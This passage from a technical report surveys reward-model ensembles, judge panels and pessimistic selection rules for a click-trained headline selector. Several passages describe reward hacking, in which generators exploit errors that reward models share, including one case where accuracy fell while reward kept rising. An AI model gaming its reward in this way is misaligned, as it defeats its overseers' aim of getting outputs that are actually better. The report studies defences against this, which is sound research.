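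The amount of selection may also explain why the studies favour different rules. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between rules, with the mean usually at or near the top, whereas Coste and colleagues found that the mean failed under heavy selection with noisy labels. With more candidates, one is more likely to get an extreme score from a single faulty model, and the mean is the rule most affected by such a score.

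Eisenstein and colleagues attribute their more cautious conclusion partly to using human preferences instead of synthetic labels. Human labels can contain consistent biases, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, which every reward model can learn and exaggerate, whereas flipping labels at random adds noise without teaching every model the same preference. Coste and colleagues also trained each generator for a fixed number of steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained to approximate convergence at each penalty strength, which gave the generator more opportunity to find a flaw the reward models shared.

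### Cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one, so researchers have looked for ways for the models to share a network. One design puts several small output layers, or heads, on a single large network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three heads led to about the same gold score in training as three complete reward models. Another gives each reward model its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a shared network. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found that adapters resist reward hacking better than separate heads.

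Weight averaging combines several fine-tuned models into one by averaging their parameters, and the result takes no more compute to run than any one of them. WARM, the best-known version, starts all the models from the same pretrained model and varies their training settings.

All of these methods save money by sharing the pretrained network, but varying that network helped most in Eisenstein's experiment. They may suit a team whose main problem is random variation between training runs, but they are a poor defence against a bias in the data. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other robust reward models on preference data that favoured a bias. All three scored biased answers higher, so the share of biased winners rose almost identically for each as the number of candidates in best-of-n grew. This is the closest published test of the doubt about ensembles, although WARM merges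 its members before scoring, so their scores cannot disagree.

### Mixed model families and panels of judges

Combining models from different companies can add variety, but the models can still share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine prompted judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake.

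Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Two judges from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. On RewardBench, where the judges compared two answers, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Its majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. A team needs reliable labels to identify the best judge, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice without them. With such labels, using one good judge may be both cheaper and more accurate.

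The average correlation between judges' errors can understate how often all the judges are wrong together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half of the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, on an eighth or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured shared errors among 67 language models that answered mathematics problems rather than judging answers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share predicted by a standard model based on their pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that a team should count unanimous errors directly.

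Afrin and Shihab used five learned judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school-level mathematics problems. Averaging the judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the judges achieved individually, on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate rules, including the minimum score and an uncertainty penalty, was clearly better than the mean. Perfect selection would have reached 37%. However, the generator was very weak, solving only 3% of the problems on a single try, which makes the few correct answers hard to find.

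The most favourable result comes from *CTTS* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025). For each question, the system looked up similar questions with known answers and used whichever of eight reward models, or weighted combination of them, had ranked answers to those questions most accurately. The full system beat ordinary best-of-n by an average of 4.8 points over seven benchmarks, but it also used ten generators and merged their answers, so the reward models account for only part of the gain. Choosing among reward models makes sense when each is strong in a different subject, such as mathematics or programming. Click models trained on one company's emails are less likely to specialise in this way.

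A generator trained against a mixed panel of judges can still learn to exploit errors they share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four language models from different families, one of which was the generator. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but accuracy on mathematics problems improved early and then fell while the reward kept rising.

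### Five models, one click log

None of these experiments used ensembles trained on clicks, so applying their results to a headline selector is an inference. But the way click logs are produced gives good reason to expect the models to share errors. Each fault in the log should affect agreement between the models differently.

Shared errors are clearest when outcomes arrive late. In the earlier example, "Ends tonight" sold more than the plain description on the first day but less in the end. Five models trained on one-day labels would all learn to prefer urgency, and more one-day data would make them agree more strongly. Surface cues can also cause shared errors. If 80% of winning answers are longer, as in an example from Liu, Xiong and colleagues' *RRM* (2024), every model can learn to favour length.

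The log has little or no data on kinds of candidates that the old selector rarely or never sent. If it almost never sent lines that quote a neighbour, all five models have to extrapolate to predict how readers would respond to one. Their predictions might differ, which would be a useful warning, but models that start from the same pretrained network tend to make similar predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data for this reason. The models may therefore agree about such a line even though none of them was trained on enough data to predict the response.

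An ensemble can help more when clicks are sparse, provided that its members do not all learn from the same clicks. In the earlier example, about 58 of 1,000 phrases with no effect on readers looked like winners by chance, and five models trained on that log would all learn from the same 58 false winners. If the team split the users at random and trained one model on each half, only about three phrases would look like winners in both halves. But each model would have half as many clicks from which to learn real preferences.

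### Diversity that might be worth paying for

If the shared errors come from the log, the reward models need different evidence, which new random seeds will not provide. The table lists some ways to vary the evidence or the starting model.

| What differs between members | Error it could expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for outcomes, such as 1 or 30 days | Urgent wording that only speeds up purchases | The 30-day model is always a month behind |
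| Outcome, such as clicks, returns or complaints | Misleading lines that attract clicks | Rare outcomes give noisy labels |
| Exposure policy, such as the selector's log or random sends | Styles that the selector wrongly rejects | Some users see weaker lines |
| Pretrained model | Shared guesses about unfamiliar lines | The team has to obtain and run several networks |

Chai's results offer some encouragement for training reward models on different outcomes. Retention was highest when two engagement signals were combined, though this may have been chance. Averaging models that predict different outcomes reduces error, but it also changes the target being optimized. If one model predicts clicks and another predicts complaints, they may both be right when they disagree about an alarming line, because the line could attract both.

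A reward model whose errors differ more from those of the other models is often less accurate, because it learns from less data or rarer outcomes. Suppose the existing model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the new model's error has a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging the two equally reduces the error variance only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.25. At a correlation of 0.8, the average has 41% more error variance than the existing model alone. The team could give the less accurate model less weight, but it would have to estimate the right weight from the same scarce data.

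Before adding reward models, a team can measure how correlated its current models' errors are. To estimate each model's error on a subject line, it can subtract the click rate measured in random sends from the model's prediction. Afrin and Shihab point out that noise in the measured rate enters every model's apparent error, so it looks like a flaw that all the models share. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the noise is as large as each model's own error, the apparent correlation is 0.75.

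Their remedy is to use two independent measurements. For clicks, the team can randomly split the recipients of each line into two groups and calculate one model's error from the first group and another model's from the second. The team then uses the covariance between the two errors. Chance errors in the two groups are unrelated, so they cancel out on average. This method works better for clicks than for learned judges, whose mistakes may be related. It cannot detect a difference between clicks and true value.

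### Testing diversity on users

A live experiment could show whether different evidence is worth collecting. The company would train one ensemble of five models on its ordinary log, changing only the seeds. It would train a second ensemble of five models on data with different outcome windows and exposure policies. It would also train a single model on all the second ensemble's data, because any improvement from that ensemble might come from the extra data rather than from combining models. All three selectors would choose from the same candidates.

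The most informative posts are those where all five models in the ordinary ensemble agree on a line and the diverse ensemble picks another. The company could test these posts by sending each line to a random group and waiting for return visits. The ordinary ensemble's line should win if its models agree because they are right, and lose if they agree because they all learned from a log with the same gaps and early labels. The losses could show the company which kinds of line those models misjudge.

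Detecting a rise in the return rate from 23.0% to 23.6% would take about 77,000 sends per group. With three groups and 600 sends per post, the company would need about 385 posts on which the selectors differ. It should choose the combination rule beforehand, since trying several rules and reporting the best would bring back the winner's curse.

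## Whether pessimism about unfamiliar candidates helps or does harm

Several reward models can agree on a bad line, so some researchers prefer to make the selector cautious wherever its evidence is thin. The usual method is to rank candidates by a lower confidence bound, a value that the truth probably exceeds, instead of by the best estimate:

lower bound = estimate − λ × uncertainty

The constant λ sets the degree of pessimism. If errors are normal, the uncertainty is a standard error, and λ is 2, the true value falls below the bound about 2% of the time. An optimistic selector adds the same amount instead of subtracting it.

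The choice between them matters most when some candidates have much more data than others. Suppose a company has click records for three styles of subject line. The bounds are two standard errors from the average.

| Style | Sends | Clicks | Lower bound | Average | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Question | 1,000 | 55 | 4.1% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
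| Quotation from a neighbour | 200 | 10 | 1.9% | 5.0% | 8.1% |

The plain summary has the highest lower bound, the question has the highest average, and the quotation has the highest upper bound. The quotation has the same average as the plain summary, but the pessimistic rule, which ranks by lower bound, puts it last because so few people have seen it.

A newly generated line has no clicks, so a method has to estimate its uncertainty from something else. Most of the methods below differ mainly in what they use.

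### Treating rare text as risky

Regularised best-of-n, which Jinnai and colleagues proposed in 2024, lowers the score of unusual candidates. Ichihara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the penalty is the KL divergence between always choosing line y and the generator's ordinary output. That divergence is log(1/π(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the generator writes y, so the selector picks the line with the highest value of:

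r(y) − β log(1/π(y))

With β = 0.1, a line that the generator writes once in a million attempts needs a score 0.69 higher than one it writes once in a thousand. Longer lines usually have lower probabilities because they contain more words, so this version tends to favour short ones.

The other version subtracts from each candidate's score β times its average distance from all the candidates for the same post, measured between a language model's numerical representations of their meaning. If four of five lines describe a stolen bike and the fifth makes a joke, the joke's score drops the most.

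Ichihara and colleagues explain why such penalties can protect against reward hacking. They study a version that chooses at random with probabilities proportional to π(y) exp(r(y)/β), a form of the soft selection described earlier. This is the best policy if an adversary can corrupt the reward model's scores within a certain budget. The budget lets the adversary overstate a single line's score by at most β log(1/π(y)), the same amount that the first version subtracts, so the method assumes that rarer lines may be more overrated.

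That assumption can fail when the generator has changed. A line that is common in the new generator's output gets almost no penalty, even if it is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The benefit of pessimism may also come simply from controlling answer length, since a rule that regularised only length did as well as the more complex penalties or better in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments.

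### Coverage and InferenceTimePessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selector could do with an imperfect reward model. Their answer depends on coverage, meaning how often the generator already writes the kind of text that an ideal system would write. They measure it with a coefficient:

C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over the ideal system's output

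Here π*(y) is the probability that the ideal system writes y, and a higher C means worse coverage. If good lines make up 4% of the generator's output, and the ideal system writes only those lines, in the same relative proportions as the generator, C is 25.

Let ε be the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on the generator's ordinary output. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, there is a case in which it falls short of the ideal system by at least:

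¼ × ε × √C

With C = 25 and an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.125. A better generator or a more accurate reward model can reduce it, but more candidates cannot remove it.

Best-of-n may not get close to this limit. The bound on its shortfall has one term that shrinks as C/n, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good line, and another that grows as ε√n, where ε is the reward model's error, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an overrated line. With an error of 0.1, the second term reaches the full range of the scale at 100 candidates. Even with the best n, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε, so reducing the error to an eighth reduces the bound only to a quarter.

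Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each candidate a weight that rises in a straight line with its score:

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

The system chooses the cutoff c so that the average weight is 1. It then goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none, it returns an additional ordinary candidate. Suppose five candidates score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.35, and the ideal selection probabilities are 55%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 0%.

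With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.2, the weights can make a line at most six times as common as it is in the generator's output, however many candidates the system draws. A flaw in 1% of candidates would therefore appear in at most about 6% of choices, compared with 92% for best-of-256 in the earlier example of a rare flaw. The same limit applies to excellent lines. If 1% of candidates are outstanding, users see them at most about 6% of the time, even if the reward model identifies every one.

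Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-n on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using 8,192 candidates and four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the generator, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. Its clearest gain was on school-level mathematics with the weakest reward model, where it raised accuracy by 0.9% while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more, by 13.1% compared with 12.4%.

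The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report the best β for each combination but did not tune the number of candidates for best-of-n. They suspect that the differences were small because every answer was either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal under that condition, much as Sriraman and Block found for win rate. Subject lines vary more in quality, so pessimism could help more there, but these tests are not evidence that it would.

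### Adjusting the caution to each prompt

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found that InferenceTimePessimism avoided a decline but stopped improving early. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the scores for each prompt. The system should pursue high scores when they are rare and be more careful when many candidates score near the maximum. They call the latter case "heavy-tailed", using the term for the distribution of the scores, whereas earlier sections used it for the errors behind them.

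Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates the crowding from the K highest of n scores, where K is about √n. With scores between 0 and 1, in descending order from r₁:

κ = (1/K) Σ log[(1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − rᵢ)]

Suppose a post has 16 candidates, so K is 4. If the five highest scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.80, κ is 1.38. If they are 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.55 and 0.50, κ is 0.16. The system converts κ into a setting between 1 and 2:

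α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

The weights rise exponentially with the score when α is near 1, as in soft best-of-n, and linearly when α is 2, as in InferenceTimePessimism. With κ₀ = 0.5, the crowded scores above give α = 1.73 and the others give 1.24.

Hsu and colleagues tested up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three generators and four reward models. Performance with best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than InferenceTimePessimism and largely avoided the fall. Results were similar on chatbot prompts, where a second reward model supplied the true value.

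Because κ depends only on the scores, the method can't distinguish five excellent subject lines from five overrated ones if both sets produce the same κ. It also needs many candidates. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ can be very noisy with fewer than 50, and a best-of-5 selector would have to base it on the top two or three scores.

### Caution: penalising unfamiliar features

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that InferenceTimePessimism penalises unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is. It reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a system for reaching situations it cannot predict well.

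The team first takes the reward model's internal representation of each answer from one of its middle layers. They then train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce this representation on typical answers from the generator. The predictor becomes accurate on familiar answers and stays inaccurate on strange ones, so its error measures unfamiliarity. The selector picks the answer with the highest value of:

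r(y) − λ × prediction error(y)

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to school-level mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. They tested it on new GSM8K questions, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The table shows accuracy when the selector chose among 512 answers.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
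|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty added 9.6 points, mostly by preventing a decline in accuracy as the number of candidates grew. The reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer candidates, so a team that had chosen a good limit on candidates would have gained only about 2 points from the penalty.

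The more surprising result, in the last column, is that the system did better on the two harder tests when it ignored the reward model's score and picked the most familiar answer. The reward model was small, and its scores made the choices worse on those tests. The experiment therefore shows that caution can protect a selector from a poor reward model, but it is much weaker evidence about what caution adds to a good one.

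Part of the gain also came from formatting. The generator had instructions to put its final answer after a row of hash signs, and typical answers did so. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 even though it lacked the required ending, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer with the right ending rose from 976th to first. A company can check a required format with a few lines of code, and subject lines have no equivalent format that signals quality.

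One predictor design had about half the prediction error of a simpler one but gave lower final accuracy, 80.2% compared with 82.2%, probably because it could also reproduce unfamiliar answers. Replacing the reward model's representation with that of a random network also gave poor results, with accuracy of at most 74.9%. For headlines, the natural training set for the predictor would be the lines in the click log, since the reward model was trained on them.

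Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified model. The proof assumes that the reward model is right about familiar features and that unfamiliar features have no effect on true value. Ignoring novelty does no harm under that assumption, but a new style that readers love would violate it.

### Building pessimism into the reward model

A team can also make the reward model itself pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly test it against its own favourites. In each step, the model picks the best of n texts, and training then lowers the scores of those winners relative to ordinary texts. To stop it from lowering everything, the objective also includes the usual loss L on human preference pairs:

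average score of winners − average score of ordinary texts + βL

Suppose the reward model overrates subject lines with a false "Re:", which appear in almost none of its training pairs. Lowering their score barely changes the loss L, so training lowers the score. If these lines win in many of the training pairs, lowering their score would increase L, so the score stays high. The method therefore corrects preferences that the data does not support, but keeps those that come from corrupted labels or the wrong target.

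The team tested the method on summaries with models of 1 billion parameters, and a larger language model compared the results with human summaries. With 64 candidates, the selected summary won 39.2% of comparisons, up from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model. The gain was 9.8 percentage points with 16 candidates and 2.6 with 128. Results with the ordinary reward model were still improving at 128 candidates, so the benefit did not come from preventing a decline.

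Xu and colleagues at the University of Illinois then trained generators with both reward models, with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the original generator:

| Reward model | Win rate with divergence penalty | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Either safeguard was enough, and using both was worse than using one. The best generator had also moved very far from the original, which is evidence against treating distance alone as a sign of poor quality.

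Other training methods use the worst plausible reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of several reward estimates, much like the minimum rule for ensembles. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) warns that this can be too cautious. If the set of plausible reward models is too broad, at least one of them will penalise almost any change, and the generator will hardly change. But according to *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), staying near the original generator is not always cautious enough, because a few lucky labels can still make a rarely tested choice look good.

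### Penalising uncertain estimates from a log

Counterfactual risk minimisation applies pessimism to logged feedback. In the paper that introduced it, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, start from the propensity-weighted estimate of how a new selector would perform. Such estimates are reliable for a selector that resembles the old one and very noisy for one that often picks candidates the old one rarely showed. Choosing the highest estimate therefore brings back the winner's curse. Their method caps the largest weights and then maximises:

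estimated value − λ√(variance/N)

Here N is the number of logged sends, and the variance is that of the weighted results.

In the earlier log, a system showed line A 9,500 times and line B 500 times. The weighted click rates were 5% for A and 6% for B, with standard errors of 0.2 and 1.1 points. With λ = 2, always showing A scores 4.6% and always showing B scores 3.8%, so the method keeps A.

Swaminathan and Joachims also scale the feedback so that a candidate missing from the log counts as the worst possible result. Sachdeva and colleagues described this treatment as a bias against new selectors, but Swaminathan and Joachims use it deliberately as a safeguard. Without it, a selector could get a perfect estimate, with no variance, by choosing only candidates the old system never showed.

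The variance penalty was tested on four datasets of items with several correct labels each. An old system sampled labels from its own probabilities, and the log recorded only how many guesses were wrong. The penalty reduced errors by 0.3% to 22% with one of two training procedures, and the improvement was statistically significant on every dataset with either procedure.

When the old system's guesses were made less random, the new system kept improving on the old one as long as some randomness remained. Once the guesses were almost fully predictable, the new system could only match the old system's best guesses. A variance penalty makes the choice safer but cannot provide the missing evidence.

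Calculating the variance for the penalty also requires a pass over the whole log. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this hard to scale and describes a later method that estimates the risk from random samples. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023) builds on the same idea for systems that rank items in a list.

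### What happens in the second round

The case for pessimism rests on these tests:

| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Regularised best-of-n | Prompts from two chatbot preference datasets |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Mathematics and multiple-choice questions, plus a preliminary chatbot study |
| Best-of-Tails | Mathematics and multiple-choice questions, plus chatbot prompts |
| Caution | Mathematics and reasoning questions |
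| Pessimistic reward training | Summaries and film reviews, with language models as judges |
| Counterfactual risk minimisation | Labelling tasks with simulated feedback |

None of these experiments used engagement from real users. Because the system's choices never became new training data, the experiments may also understate the harm pessimism would do in a live product. A system that rejects an unfamiliar answer to a mathematics problem loses at most that one answer, but when it rejects an unfamiliar style of headline, the company also doesn't find out whether readers like that style.

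Suppose the true click rates for the three styles at the start of this section are 5.0% for plain summaries, 5.2% for questions and 7.0% for quotations. Three companies begin with the same records, and each sends 10,000 more emails in the style its rule selects. For simplicity, the clicks match the true rates exactly.

| Rule | Style sent | Clicks | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Plain summary | 500 | Plain summary |
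| Average | Question | 520 | Question |
| Upper bound | Quotation | 700 | Quotation |

The optimistic company now has 10,200 sends for quotations and a lower bound of 6.5%, so even a pessimistic rule would choose them. The pessimistic company still has 200 sends and a lower bound of 1.9%. Its extra data has only made it more certain about plain summaries, whose lower bound has risen to 4.7%.

The company that uses averages also misses quotations, so pessimism is not the only cause of the problem, but it does make the mistake harder to correct. A company using averages would try quotations if the averages for the other two styles fell below 5%, whereas a company using the pessimistic rule would not try them until the lower bounds for those styles fell below 1.9%.

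Optimism can also lose clicks. If quotations had a click rate of 3%, the optimistic company would get 300 clicks from them instead of the 500 it would get from plain summaries. A company has good reason to be pessimistic when most new styles are bad and showing a bad one does lasting harm.

Defenders of pessimism can reply that the company can explore with only part of its traffic. Suppose it sends 3% of emails in a randomly chosen style and picks the style with the highest lower bound for the rest. In each round of 10,000 emails, quotations get 100 sends. After seven rounds, they have 59 clicks from 900 sends and a lower bound of 4.91%, just above 4.84% for plain summaries. The company switches to quotations, and its clicks per round rise from about 502 to 696. If quotations had a click rate of only 3%, the company would lose about two clicks per round by testing them.

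This reply is strong when feedback is quick. If the outcome is a return visit a month later, seven rounds could take more than half a year. The company could instead use quotations in all 700 test sends in the first round. It would still lose about 14 clicks in total if the style is bad, but it would know the result after a month. It should record the propensities and remove clearly false or harmful lines before the random choice.

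Random sends do not solve every problem that pessimism leaves. A familiar, misleading style may have a high click rate and hundreds of thousands of sends, so its lower bound is also high. Similarly, "Ends tonight" can have a precise one-day purchase rate that favours it over a line that sells more over a longer period. Pessimism protects against uncertainty about the recorded outcome, but in these cases that outcome is known precisely and is the wrong measure. Pessimism can even make matters worse by ranking a new, honest style below an old, misleading one.

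### Keeping a trusted default

A pairwise selector can be conservative by keeping a default line, such as the opening words of the post, unless it has good evidence that another line is better. It replaces the default only if the lower bound on the new line's chance of beating it exceeds 50%.

If the reward model produces a score gap g in the challenger's favour, with a standard error e, the lower bound is:

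σ(g − 2e)

A gap of 0.4 gives an estimated 60% chance of winning. If e is 0.15, the lower bound is 52% and the challenger replaces the default. If e is 0.3, the lower bound is 45% and the default stays. An ordinary selector would switch in both cases.

Comparing every challenger with the same default also keeps the choice from depending on which candidates happen to be paired, as it can in a tournament. If several challengers pass, the system can choose the one with the highest lower bound. But adding challengers makes it more likely that an overrated one passes. If each of five has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, and the errors are independent, at least one passes about 12% of the time. Requiring a lead of 2.6 standard errors instead of 2 lowers this to about 2.5%.

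Estimating e is the hard part. Disagreement between several reward models is convenient to measure, but it leaves out the errors they share. Checking the predictions against live results is safer. The company can collect past cases in which the reward model gave the challenger a 55% to 60% chance of winning and count how often the challenger won a live test against the default. If it won 228 of 400 tests, or 57%, the lower bound is 52%, so challengers in this range can replace the default. With the same win rate over only 100 tests, the lower bound is 47%, which is below the 50% needed to replace it.

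Noisy labels make this rule more cautious. If challengers really win 60% of the time, about 100 tests are enough to put the lower bound above one half, but if chance flips a quarter of the results, the company needs about 400. The company should also count results for new styles separately, because a good record with plain summaries is weak evidence that the reward model judges quotations well. A new style will have few results at first, so the rule will keep selecting the default until random sends provide more.

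Baidu's headline system uses a similar rule but relies on live clicks instead of predictions, so when a new headline's performance is uncertain, the system tests it more instead of rejecting it. Baidu's live test did not compare this rule with a less cautious one, so it is still unknown whether the caution itself helps.
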